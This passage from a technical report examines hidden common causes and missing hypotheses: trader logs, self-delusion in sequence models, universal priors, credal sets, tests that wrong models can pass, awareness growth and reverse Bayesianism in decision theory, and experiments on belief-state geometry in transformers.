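Any possible log is equally probable under both accounts, so Bayes' rule multiplies the accounts' probabilities by the same number. A model that starts with even odds between them still has even odds after a million days, and the effect of buying remains a known unknown. If the hypothesis space contains only the account in which buying raises the price, the model is wrongly certain of that effect after seeing the same log.

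An intervention can distinguish the accounts. Suppose the trader tosses a coin each evening and buys whenever it lands heads, ignoring the news. If the news causes the price movements, forced purchases precede a rise only half the time. The chance that k forced purchases all precede rises, leaving the error undetected, is 2^(−k). That is 1 in 8 after three purchases and less than 1 in 1,000 after ten. A single fall refutes the claim that buying always raises the price. Weaker effects take longer to test. If buying raised the chance of a rise from 50% to 60%, she would need about 200 forced purchases for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

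Forcing the action works only if the choice is independent of the news. If the trader's boss orders her to buy on days when he has seen good news, the new log looks exactly like the old one. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) show that a prediction of what follows an action is also a prediction of the action's effect if the actions are random, or if no unmeasured variable influences both the action and the outcome. Every action must also have some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. Otherwise, the model only predicts what happens when someone is seen to take the action.

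Kori and Russo also ask which disagreements between models matter. A robot's internal model might store a red block in slot 1 and a blue one in slot 2, or the other way round. Both versions lead to the same movements, so the robot does not need evidence to tell them apart. The two accounts of the trader support different actions, so the ambiguity matters for her. To concentrate on other problems, Kori and Russo assume that the model can observe or infer every relevant common cause, but the trader's log violates that assumption.

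*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves that even the best possible predictor learned from observation has extra error under intervention when a hidden common cause shifts the average outcome. The best predictor from the trader's log gives Y = 1 whenever A = 1. On forced purchases its average squared error is 1/2, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have an error of 1/4. The difference of 1/4 is the squared gap between the two predictions, (1 − 0.5)², and more logs cannot reduce it. Song and Cai also show that in a system with several connected parts, such as payment and shipping in an online shop, the error can grow, shrink or cancel as it passes from one part to another.

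They also calculate how many trials it takes to find the real causal links between parts. The chance of missing at least one is at most

L × e^(−Nqr)

where L is the number of real links, N the number of trials for each, q the chance that a trial really carries out the intervention, and r the chance of then detecting a response. With 20 links and both chances at one half, 31 trials per link bring the bound below 1%. But the rule they analyze accepts a link after a single apparent response, and the theorem does not limit how many false links it accepts. The calculation also takes the list of parts as given. A shop's model with no term for the warehouse could test every pair on its list and still miss the warehouse.

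### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

When a model starts to act, a hidden common cause can lead it to treat its own actions as evidence about that cause. Suppose a sequence model, which predicts each entry in a record from those before it, learns the trader's log and then trades by sampling from its own predictions. It has no access to the news, so it buys at random half the time. Once "bought" is in its history, the model predicts a rise with certainty, as if its random choice showed that the news was good, because a rise followed every purchase in the log.

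Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and analyze it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model trained on the expert's record picks a box at random and expects the prize with probability 1, although its real chance is one half. In the standard notation, do(A = 1) means that something outside the recorded process set A to 1. For the trader, where the news causes both,

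P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1/2

The same mistake can keep a model from learning even when it gets feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any given rival, should fall to a third of their previous value, because a loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best. But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert would choose arm 3 six times as often if it were the best. Each loss therefore doubles the odds in favor of arm 3.

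In one simulated run of 20 pulls, this error led the model to choose the wrong arm 19 times, and it won only 5 payouts. Another run mostly chose a different wrong arm, and a third found the best one. When Ortega and colleagues treated the model's past actions as interventions, all three runs mainly chose the best arm by the end. Three runs per method only illustrate the problem, but the doubling follows directly from the probabilities.

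If θ is the hidden cause, a the action and o the result, an observer of the expert should update using P(θ)P(a | θ)P(o | θ, a). A model that chose the action itself should correct this by removing P(a | θ), which leaves P(θ)P(o | θ, a). Conventional reinforcement learning usually makes this correction automatically, because it treats actions as inputs that the agent sets, not as evidence. In general, the correction requires knowing the causal structure. For example, if the prize moved into whichever box the player chose, the choice would be evidence about its location.

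Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train sequence models without writing out the causal structure by hand. The model chooses an action, which is added to the history. An expert who knows the hidden cause then reveals what the right action would have been, and the training procedure scores the model on the probability it gave to that action. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model has created. A log of past demonstrations isn't enough, because it doesn't show what would have followed a different action under the same hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such logs alone as an open problem and note that even a log containing every possible sequence would not solve it.

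Douglas and colleagues tested another remedy, retraining the model on the results of its own actions. Their game used a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of ten switches was the same in every game, while the other five changed at random. The demonstrators knew the full code, so in their records the lock opened as soon as they had set the last switch. A small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learned from these records and expected the lock to open after its own guesses too. Retraining removed most of this false confidence. The gap between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the five random settings.

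The hidden cause can also be the skill of whoever produced the data. In another of Douglas and colleagues' games, players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so winners are twice as likely to have started with a heart. A model that imitates winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always choose three diamonds if it started with a diamond. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then to 2:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal strategy in finite games, as long as the original model gives every action some chance.

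Language models could make the same mistake with facts. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model asked who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then predicts its next words from text that includes the guess. In human writing, people who name an author usually know who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper. This is only a possible mechanism for some false statements, and their experiments did not test it on a large language model. Ortega and colleagues remark that the hidden information behind human text may be an unknown unknown, in which case nobody can write down the correction explicitly.

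This problem can also affect current designs for robots and other agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes "world-action models", which learn to predict actions and future observations together. These models use the same joint distribution to choose an action and to predict its consequences. If the demonstrations came from human operators who could see something the robot's cameras could not, both the choices and the predictions can contain the trader's error. Data from the robot's own random or exploratory actions would reduce the risk, for the same reason that forced trades do.

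### Making room for every hypothesis

One way to address misspecification caused by missing hypotheses is to include every hypothesis. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each program computes probabilities for the next observation, and a program L bits long receives a weight of about 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. The model's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

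The guarantee follows from the weights. If some 1,000-bit program describes the true process, the average gives any sequence at least 2^(−1,000) times the probability that the true program gives it. Its total extra loss can never exceed 1,000 bits, even over an endless sequence. In the workshop, some short program includes an unobserved condition that switches slowly between dry and damp. The universal predictor would eventually learn to use that program, and so would have a term for the hidden cause without being given humidity as a variable.

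No computer can calculate this average, because that would require knowing which programs run forever without producing an answer. Any practical version must restrict the programs' length or running time, so its hypothesis space is again limited. Even at a length of 50 bits, there are more than a quadrillion possible programs. The guarantee also depends on the programming language. A process that takes 1,000 bits in one language might take 1,500 in another, which allows 500 more bits of loss.

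A universal prior doesn't help distinguish the two accounts of the trader's log. The prior includes both, but they give the log the same probability, so the log doesn't change the relative weights set by their program lengths. The prior may favor the shorter account, but an account's length is not evidence about what a forced purchase would do.

A simpler reply is to list the known hypotheses and add a catch-all for the rest, but Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't supply one. Suppose the workshop glues 100 joints in dry air and then 100 in damp air, and 90 of the dry joints and 10 of the damp ones hold. A fixed rate of 0.5 gives this exact sequence a probability of 2^(−200). If the catch-all treats every sequence as equally likely, it gives the same probability, so a catch-all that starts at, say, 1% stays there. If the catch-all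 includes the account in which the rate drops from 0.9 to 0.1 halfway through, that account gives the sequence a probability of about 2^(−94). The catch-all's probability then rises almost to 1, even if this account makes up only a billionth of the catch-all's initial probability.

To choose between these answers, someone must list the hypotheses in the catch-all and weight each one, but a listed hypothesis is no longer unknown. In practice, analysts can leave the catch-all out of the calculation and treat a poor fit as a reason to look for new hypotheses. How an agent should redistribute its beliefs after finding one is a separate question for decision theory.

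### Sets of probabilities

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that when a model has no information about something, its uncertainty should be represented by a set of probabilities, often called a credal set, instead of a single probability. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1/52. If the deck might contain duplicates, have cards missing or combine several packs, they would use a range of probabilities instead of one number. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), uses the width of such a set to measure epistemic uncertainty.

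The trader's log shows how a set of probabilities can represent what the data leave open, which a single number can't. On half the days, she chose to buy and the price rose, so a forced purchase would have changed nothing. On the other half, she didn't buy, and the log doesn't show what a purchase would have done. Without any assumption about the hidden cause, the chance that the price rises after a forced purchase is therefore between 50% and 100%. This range includes both accounts, and more logs don't narrow it. The economist Charles Manski popularized bounds of this kind in the 1990s.

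However, the model needs another rule to act on a set of probabilities. A cautious trader might plan for the lowest one, 50%. Manchingal and colleagues describe taking the center of the set as a single estimate. Here that would be 75%, which neither account predicts.

A set also does not protect against an assumption that all its members share. The statistician Peter Walley devised a method that starts from many different priors and reports the range of their answers. With a common setting of this method, 50 successes in 100 joints give a range of about 0.49 to 0.51 for the chance that the next joint holds, and after 10,000 joints the range is only 0.0002 wide. The range narrows toward 0.5 because every prior in the set assumes a fixed rate. Similarly, in the deck example, a range of probabilities for each of the 52 standard cards does not cover a tarot card.

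Manchingal and colleagues say that Bayesian methods tend to represent ignorance as if it were knowledge. As with the coins earlier, a single averaged prediction does this, but a full Bayesian model, which also keeps a distribution over possible decks, does not. Their stronger point is that someone must choose the initial distribution, and with little data that choice can determine the answer. They acknowledge that Bayesian models with several layers of priors can address some of the problem but require a lot of computation. In their image-recognition tests, set-based methods generally did better than Bayesian and ensemble methods at flagging unfamiliar pictures. However, proponents of set-based methods ran these tests, and flagging a strange picture is a different task from detecting a missing cause behind familiar data.

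### Tests that a wrong model can pass

If no prior can be relied on to include the missing cause, a model's users can at least look for signs that something is wrong. Physicists have long done this, and Cruz-Martinez and colleagues review three kinds of test.

Goodness-of-fit tests check whether the model reproduces the observed data. One version trains a classifier to distinguish real observations from the model's simulated ones. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is wrong somewhere. The result depends on what the classifier receives. In the workshop with slowly changing weather, it could learn nothing from single joints, since half of them hold in both the real and simulated data, but it would easily tell real sequences of 20 joints from simulated ones. For the trader's log, it could never beat chance, because the wrong account simulates the log perfectly.

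Another approach is to split the data along a boundary that matters physically. In the workshop, comparing two weeks could reveal a rate of 90% in one and 10% in the other, where the model expects 50% in both. Cosmologists do this when they fit a model to light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and use it to predict how fast the universe is expanding now. The prediction disagrees with measurements based on exploding stars. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues say researchers still dispute whether the cause is new physics or an error in one of the measurements.

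In a closure test, researchers generate artificial data from a law they chose and check whether their method recovers it. This can expose a programming error or a biased estimation method. But the artificial data contain only causes the researchers thought to include. If someone simulates joints with a fixed rate of 0.7, the workshop's model will return 0.7 and pass.

None of these tests can confirm a model, because even a model with the wrong causes can fit all the data collected so far. A failed test also doesn't show what is wrong. In 1998, two teams measuring how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing found that it was speeding up, and their old model turned out to be missing dark energy. In 2011, an experiment called OPERA appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the cause was faulty timing equipment. In both cases, only further investigation could show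 whether the theory or the instrument was at fault.

Once physicists suspect a particular flaw, they can turn it from an unknown unknown into a known unknown by adding a term for it to the model and widening the error bars. But Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that a correction flexible enough to absorb every discrepancy may absorb a real discovery. Designing the measurement differently can sometimes protect against flaws that nobody has thought of. For example, if an unnoticed fault makes a detector miss 7% of each of two kinds of particle, both counts are wrong but their ratio is still correct. This works only if the fault reduces both counts by the same proportion.

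They suggest that large language models could help by generating many alternative simulators to test against the data, which human teams rarely have time to do. This would add hypotheses that one team had not considered, but it would also produce many plausible explanations for each anomaly, and researchers would have to choose among them. Two explanations can fit the same observations and still differ in value. The Lorentz transformations, equations relating the measurements of observers in relative motion, were at first introduced ad hoc to fit experiments on electromagnetism. Einstein later derived them from simple principles that also applied to situations the earlier account did not cover.

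## Decision theory: how beliefs change when a new possibility is discovered

When someone discovers a hypothesis missing from a model, its probability has to be taken from the hypotheses already there. Philosophers and economists say an agent undergoes **awareness growth** when she adds a possibility she had not previously considered. Bayes' rule can eliminate hypotheses but can't add a missing one. Nor can an agent use it to condition on an event she has never thought of, because she has no probability for that event. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, point out that the set of possibilities a Bayesian agent considers can therefore only shrink, although people often discover new ones.

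They build the agent's universe from actions and outcomes. A state specifies which outcome each action would produce, so two actions and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. A discovery can change the set of states in three ways.

| Discovery | Example | States afterwards | Effect on the four old states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outcome | Columbus reaches an unknown continent | 9 | All remain, and five new ones join them |
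| New action | Inventors learn to record sound | 8 | Each splits into two |
| New link between an action and an outcome | Doctors learn how yellow fever spreads | 4 | At least one no longer has probability zero |

In the yellow-fever case, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried the disease bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but assigned zero probability to a connection between them. In the lamp example from the start of this report, the blue light is a new outcome, and the second switch splits the old states much as a new action does.

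### Keeping the old odds

Suppose a mechanic thinks a car won't start because of either a flat battery (probability 2/3) or a broken starter motor (1/3). A colleague tells her that the cause could also be an immobilizer, an anti-theft device she had never heard of, and she gives that possibility a probability of 0.4. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, **reverse Bayesianism**, the battery must remain twice as likely as the starter, so their probabilities become 0.4 and 0.2. If she later rules out the immobilizer, Bayes' rule reverses this change and restores the original 2/3 and 1/3, which explains the name.

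The rule follows from an assumption about choices. If the mechanic values money in proportion to its amount, she is at first indifferent between winning $100 if the battery is flat and $200 if the starter is broken. Neither bet pays anything if the immobilizer is at fault, so Karni and Vierø assume that she remains indifferent after hearing about immobilizers. This requires her to still consider a flat battery twice as likely as a broken starter. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) showed that the rule also holds for agents who do not maximize expected utility, as long as their choices reflect definite probabilities. Valenzuela-Stookey generalized it to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

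The mechanic's entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.52 bits, but a discovery can also reduce entropy. If the new possibility receives probability q,

new entropy = h(q) + (1 − q) × old entropy

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability q. For q = 0.4, this is 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 1.52. For q = 0.9, it is only 0.56, because the mechanic is now nearly sure that the immobilizer is to blame. In both cases the number of propositions she can represent doubles from four to eight, so an agent can end up with more questions and less uncertainty.

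The rule doesn't determine the 0.4. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. The comparison is fair for a single discovery, but a reverse Bayesian needs a new number for every discovery, whereas a Bayesian chooses initial probabilities only once.

### When a discovery is also evidence

Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, object that the mere existence of something new can be informative. In their example, a man who thinks he understands a situation completely sees someone act strangely and concludes that she is irrational. Then he becomes aware of a fact he had never considered. He now knows that his understanding was incomplete, so she may well have a good reason for her behavior, even though he has not learned that the new fact explains it.

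Suppose, for illustration, that he is 90% sure he has considered everything. If he has, the chance that she is irrational is 90%, and if he hasn't, it is 30%. His overall probability that she is irrational is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%. The discovery shows that he had missed something, so this probability falls to 30%. The odds that she is irrational drop from about 5 to 1 in favor to 7 to 3 against, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them fixed.

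Halpern and Piermont use "shadow propositions" to represent what the man might be missing. These are unnamed placeholders that appear in some of the situations he considers possible. When he becomes aware of something, he discards the situations with no placeholder for it and conditions on the rest. This update can lower his uncertainty. He may have believed that a certain claim must be true if he had missed anything, in which case the discovery makes him certain of the claim. The update can also raise his uncertainty, because he may have imagined two placeholders and not know which one the new fact fills. But if he had been certain that nothing was missing, their rule does not constrain his new beliefs.

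*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a more general rule called extended Bayesianism. A patient's probabilities are 1/2 for disease A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2. The patient had not assigned C2 a probability, so he must split C's 1/4, for example into 1/8 and 1/8. He then removes C2 and divides the remaining probabilities by 7/8, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence does not rule out any part of either. But A is now four times as likely as C, up from twice, and the entropy has fallen from 1.5 to 1.38 bits. The rule does not determine how to split C. If the patient had given C2 a probability of 1/5, A would have risen to 5/8.

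The constraints almost vanish when the evidence splits every old possibility into subcases. Suppose the doctor instead tells the patient that all three diseases have a mild and a severe form, which he did not know, and that his is mild. If 10% of A cases, 80% of B cases and 40% of C cases are mild, his probabilities become 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and B overtakes A. Other percentages could produce almost any result, except that a disease with probability zero stays at zero. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift. Discovering a missing variable is often a paradigm shift, because the variable can affect every possibility already on the list. Preserving the old odds is therefore most reasonable when the discovery adds a separate alternative, like the immobilizer, and provides no evidence about the others.

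### Betting on things nobody can name

In *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) considers an agent who samples objects without knowing in advance what they might be. She can bet that the next object will be new, or that it will match the first one, but not that it will be a red ball if she has never heard of red balls. Schipper assumes that she considers every pattern of matches possible, and that she judges two patterns equally likely if their groups of matching objects have the same sizes. For example, "the first two match and the third differs" is as likely as "the last two match and the first differs". He also assumes that, after a given number of draws, the chance of drawing a known object depends only on how often it has appeared, and the chance of drawing a new one depends only on how many different objects have appeared.

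Her beliefs must then follow the two-parameter Pitman–Yor scheme mentioned under statistical theory. After T draws with k different objects,

chance of a new object = (dk + θ) / (T + θ)

chance of an object seen m times = (m − d) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how much novelty she expects at the start, and d (0 ≤ d < 1) reflects how strongly past novelty makes her expect more.

Suppose θ = 1 and d = 0.5, and ten draws have produced one object six times, another three times and a third once. The chance of a new object is 2.5/11, or 23%. If the next draw is new, the odds between the first two objects stay at 5.5 to 2.5, as reverse Bayesianism requires, while the chance of another new object rises to 3/12, or 25%. In general, a discovery raises the agent's estimated chance of another whenever d is greater than the current estimate, although the true missing mass does not grow. With d = 0, every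 draw lowers the estimate.

Schipper shows that treating patterns symmetrically is not enough to guarantee reverse Bayesianism. A rule that the philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 treats patterns symmetrically but violates reverse Bayesianism, because each discovery increases the odds in favor of the more frequent of two known objects. Schipper suggests that a violation makes sense when a discovery changes how the agent interprets earlier events. His sampling problem excludes such reinterpretation because the agent's beliefs concern only whether an object is new, not what it is like.

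### Acting on a wrong causal model

These rules apply after a discovery. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) asks whether an agent who acts on mistaken beliefs will make the discovery at all. The agent assigns probabilities to causal models, each a set of equations for how some variables depend on others. In every period she sets one or more variables, observes others and receives a payoff. The true model never changes, but chance factors can vary between periods. After each observation she eliminates the models that gave it probability zero and reweights the others by Bayes' rule.

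An observation may eliminate every model the agent thought possible. Halpern and colleagues then give her fallback beliefs through a conditional probability system, which contains a separate set of probabilities for each collection of models that the evidence might leave. These sets must agree wherever Bayes' rule applies. For example, she may be certain of model 1, but switch to model 2 if the evidence refutes model 1, and to model 3 if it refutes both. These switches are the theorist's description of what she would believe next. She does not foresee them and plans as if one of her current models must be right, though she does value information that could help her choose among those models.

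A **steady state** is a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is the best one given the beliefs and its results never change them, so the agent repeats it forever. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part and her belief system covers the true model, because every change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. Her final beliefs may still be false.

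Their example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. In the tribe's model, performing the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0. The sun rises every morning, as both the tribe's model and the true one predict, so the belief never changes. Skipping the ritual once would refute it, but the tribe is certain of the result and sees no point in checking. The payoffs would be explained if a sunrise is worth 10 and the ritual reduces the payoff by 1, in which case the tribe loses 1 every day through its mistake.

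A little doubt might not be enough to end the ritual. Suppose the tribe gives probability ε to the ritual being useless, expects the sun to return when the ritual resumes, and values each day at 99% of the day before. If the ritual works, the tribe loses 9 by skipping it once. If it doesn't, the tribe saves 1 a day from then on, worth 100 in total. Skipping is worthwhile only if 100ε is greater than 9(1 − ε), so ε must be above about 8%. A tribe with 5% doubt would therefore be rational to continue the ritual, even though it could resolve this known unknown in one morning.

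The mistake comes to light in an example about colonial India, where a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt snakes, but it has not occurred to him that they might also breed them. In the true model,

snakes = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding

where a bounty changes both hunting and breeding from 0 to 1. His model omits breeding. The payoff is −2 for each unit of snakes, with another −1 if he pays a bounty.

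| Policy | Governor's model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 unit of snakes, payoff −2 | 1 unit of snakes, payoff −2 |
| Bounty | 0 units of snakes, payoff −1 | 2 units of snakes, payoff −5 |

The governor introduces the bounty because he expects it to improve his payoff from −2 to −1, but he gets −5. His model gave this result probability zero, so he adopts his fallback beliefs and withdraws the bounty, which brings him to a steady state. Halpern and colleagues stipulate that his fallback is the true model. If he had instead fallen back on the belief that a wet season caused the result, he might have kept the bounty.

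Whether acting reveals a missing cause can depend on how the model is mistaken. The governor and the tribe both followed their models without trying to learn anything. The governor learned because his mistaken model happened to lead him to the one action that would expose it, while the tribe kept to the one action that could never reveal its error.

When chance is involved, the agent's behavior may never settle. Suppose she chooses right or left in each period and sees only whether she wins. She considers two models. In one, right wins 75% of the time and left wins 50%, and the other reverses these figures. In fact, each side wins 50% of the time.

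While she plays right, each win multiplies the odds in favor of the model in which right is better by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Wins and losses are equally common, and a win and a loss together multiply the odds by 0.75, so ten of each reduce the odds to about 6% of their starting value. Eventually she switches to left, where her results count against left in the same way, and she keeps switching forever. Under Berk's theorem, beliefs concentrate on the nearest hypothesis, but here the nearest hypothesis depends on which side she plays, because the model in which the other side is better always predicts her results correctly.

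Every sequence of wins and losses is possible under both models, so she never turns to her fallback beliefs. A goodness-of-fit test would show that both models are wrong. After 400 plays on the right, the model that prefers right predicts about 300 wins, with a standard deviation of 9, but she will have about 200. The same test on the left refutes the other model.

### An agent that expects surprises

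The agents so far assume that one of their current models is right, however often they have had to abandon earlier ones. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who knows that she may be unaware of something. She can't say what it is, but she has two numbers for it. The first, ξ(a), is the chance she gives that action a will produce a result that her models cannot explain. The second, v*, is the total value she expects from such a discovery. In a single period, she values an action at

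ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its value under her current models)

Suppose an unfamiliar action is worth 7 according to her models, with ξ = 0.1 and v* = 50. Its total value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3. She would choose it over a familiar action that is certain to be worth 10, but not over one certain to be worth 12. If she feared surprises and set v* at −50, the total would be 1.3. A tribe that considered one day at a time, with v* = 50 and no expectation of surprise from the ritual, would skip the ritual only if it thought the chance of a surprise from skipping was above 18%.

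Over several periods, the agent also revises ξ after each result. Halpern and colleagues call the outcome an introspective steady state if her chosen action no longer changes her beliefs about the models or her values of ξ. An agent can reach this state and stop looking for new possibilities even though she knows she may be missing something.

### Where the two numbers could come from

Halpern and colleagues leave open the values of ξ and v* and the rule for revising ξ. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, show how to infer similar numbers from an agent's choices. They add "none of the above" to the agent's list of outcomes. If she is indifferent between a 10% chance of winning $100 and a bet that pays $100 if an unlisted outcome occurs, she assigns a discovery a probability of 10%. To find the value she puts on the unknown, they also let her choose bets whose prize is "whatever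 is discovered". A bet can promise this prize only in states where a discovery happens, because otherwise there would be nothing to give her.

The probability of a discovery can differ between actions. In one of Karni and Vierø's examples, a sailor bound for India believes that the usual route around Africa ends either in a safe arrival or in a shipwreck, but that sailing west might lead to something she can't describe. The probability can also change with experience. Karni and Vierø suggest that exploring the Earth left people with less to discover, while learning the structure of DNA made them think they knew less than they had supposed. Their theory allows an agent's sense of ignorance to shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery, but it must eventually shrink unless she thinks the supply of new outcomes is infinite.

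An agent's choices can reveal only numbers she already has. She could form those numbers by counting past surprises. With θ = 1 and d = 0, Schipper's formula gives a chance of 1/(T + 1) that the next try after T tries produces something new. The agent in the earlier example prefers the unfamiliar action to a safe 10 only while ξ is above 3/43, or about 7%. If she used this formula for ξ and looked only one period ahead, she would stop after 14 tries.

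Counting works only if the agent can recognize a surprise. The agent who switches between left and right never sees a result that her models rule out. If she estimated ξ by counting such results, her estimate would fall toward zero even though both of her models were wrong. Estimating v* from experience is even harder, because past discoveries may be a poor guide to the next one and an agent's record contains only the surprises she survived. Designers of game-playing programs face a similar choice when they decide how much to reward exploration.

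### From possible agents to trained models

The examples prove that a rational agent can keep a false belief forever, or never settle on one, but they don't show how often this happens or that any trained network updates its beliefs in these ways. For one common design, part of the answer follows from arithmetic. A classifier usually computes a score for each label, turns the scores into positive weights and divides each weight by their total. Weights of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose an engineer, not the classifier, discovers a new possibility and adds a third label for it with a weight of 2. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the old weights do not change, the odds between the first two labels remain 2 to 1, so the classifier satisfies reverse Bayesianism exactly. Training on examples of the new label will usually change those weights, and only an experiment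 can show whether the old odds stay the same.

The causal theory relies on similar help, because Halpern and colleagues included snake breeding, which the governor has never thought of, in the finite set of models from which he draws his fallback beliefs. Their theory describes when he will adopt that hypothesis, but not how he could invent it. Nobody writes such a set for a neural network. After training on the results of the bounty, a network might develop something that works like a variable for breeding, or it might only learn that bounties are followed by more snakes. A network of either kind would predict the same harm from another bounty, but only the first kind could predict what would happen if the governor paid the bounty and banned breeding.

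It is also unclear what would count as an inexplicable observation for a language model, since the model gives almost every sequence of words some probability. A designer could treat any sufficiently improbable observation as a surprise, but chance would then cause false alarms. Even if the model is exactly right, an event with a probability of one in a thousand will occur about a thousand times in a million independent trials.

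## Laboratory experiments: do sequence models recover hidden causes?

Researchers can test whether a network develops anything like a term for the lamp's second switch by designing a hidden cause themselves and then looking for it in the trained network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this with a small transformer.

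A transformer converts each symbol in a sequence into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier symbols, and a second step recombines the numbers at each position. The final list determines the probabilities for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues' network had four layers and 64 activations per position, and it received at most ten symbols at a time.

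### Beliefs about three hidden states

The network received only a sequence of letters (A, B or C), produced by a process with three hidden states that each match one letter. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then produces the letter that matches the resulting state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

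An ideal observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters keeps a probability for each state. For every new letter, she first adjusts the probabilities for a possible move between states, then multiplies each one by the chance that its state would produce that letter, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the first two letters are A and B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
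| Before any letter | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Rescaled: after A and B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

If B had come before A, the first two figures in the last row would be swapped, so counting the letters is not enough.

Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, which Shai and colleagues call the **belief-state geometry**. They recorded the network's activations for every possible input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that best reproduced the observer's probabilities. Plotted in the triangle, these sums formed the same fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the readout typically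 missed a probability by two percentage points or less. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the observer's probabilities among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the center of the triangle.

In this process, however, the forecast for the next letter determines the belief. The chance of an A, for example, is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1. A network that computed only forecasts would therefore pass the test.

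Shai and colleagues' second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The first bit doesn't affect the forecast for the second, but it does affect the forecast for the third once the second is known. The network kept such differences. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. (R² measures how much of the variation a fit reproduces, and 1 is perfect.) The whole pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all layers.

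The network never received names for the states, and the researchers had to supply the ideal beliefs to find those beliefs in the network. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the smallest of these. Training therefore recovers, at best, the part of a hidden cause that affects future symbols.

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the three-state experiment with much longer training. In 16 networks, the prediction error and the readout error both fell steadily over 10 million training steps, though Farrugia-Roberts notes that this is only a correlation. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the readout error later rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute the ideal beliefs exactly, so it may settle on an approximation. *Constrained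 belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have also found the geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time.

### From letters to language models

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in ordinary-looking English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations toward one of eight unrelated features at each token (a word or word fragment). The active feature stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise changed to a neighboring feature on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone.

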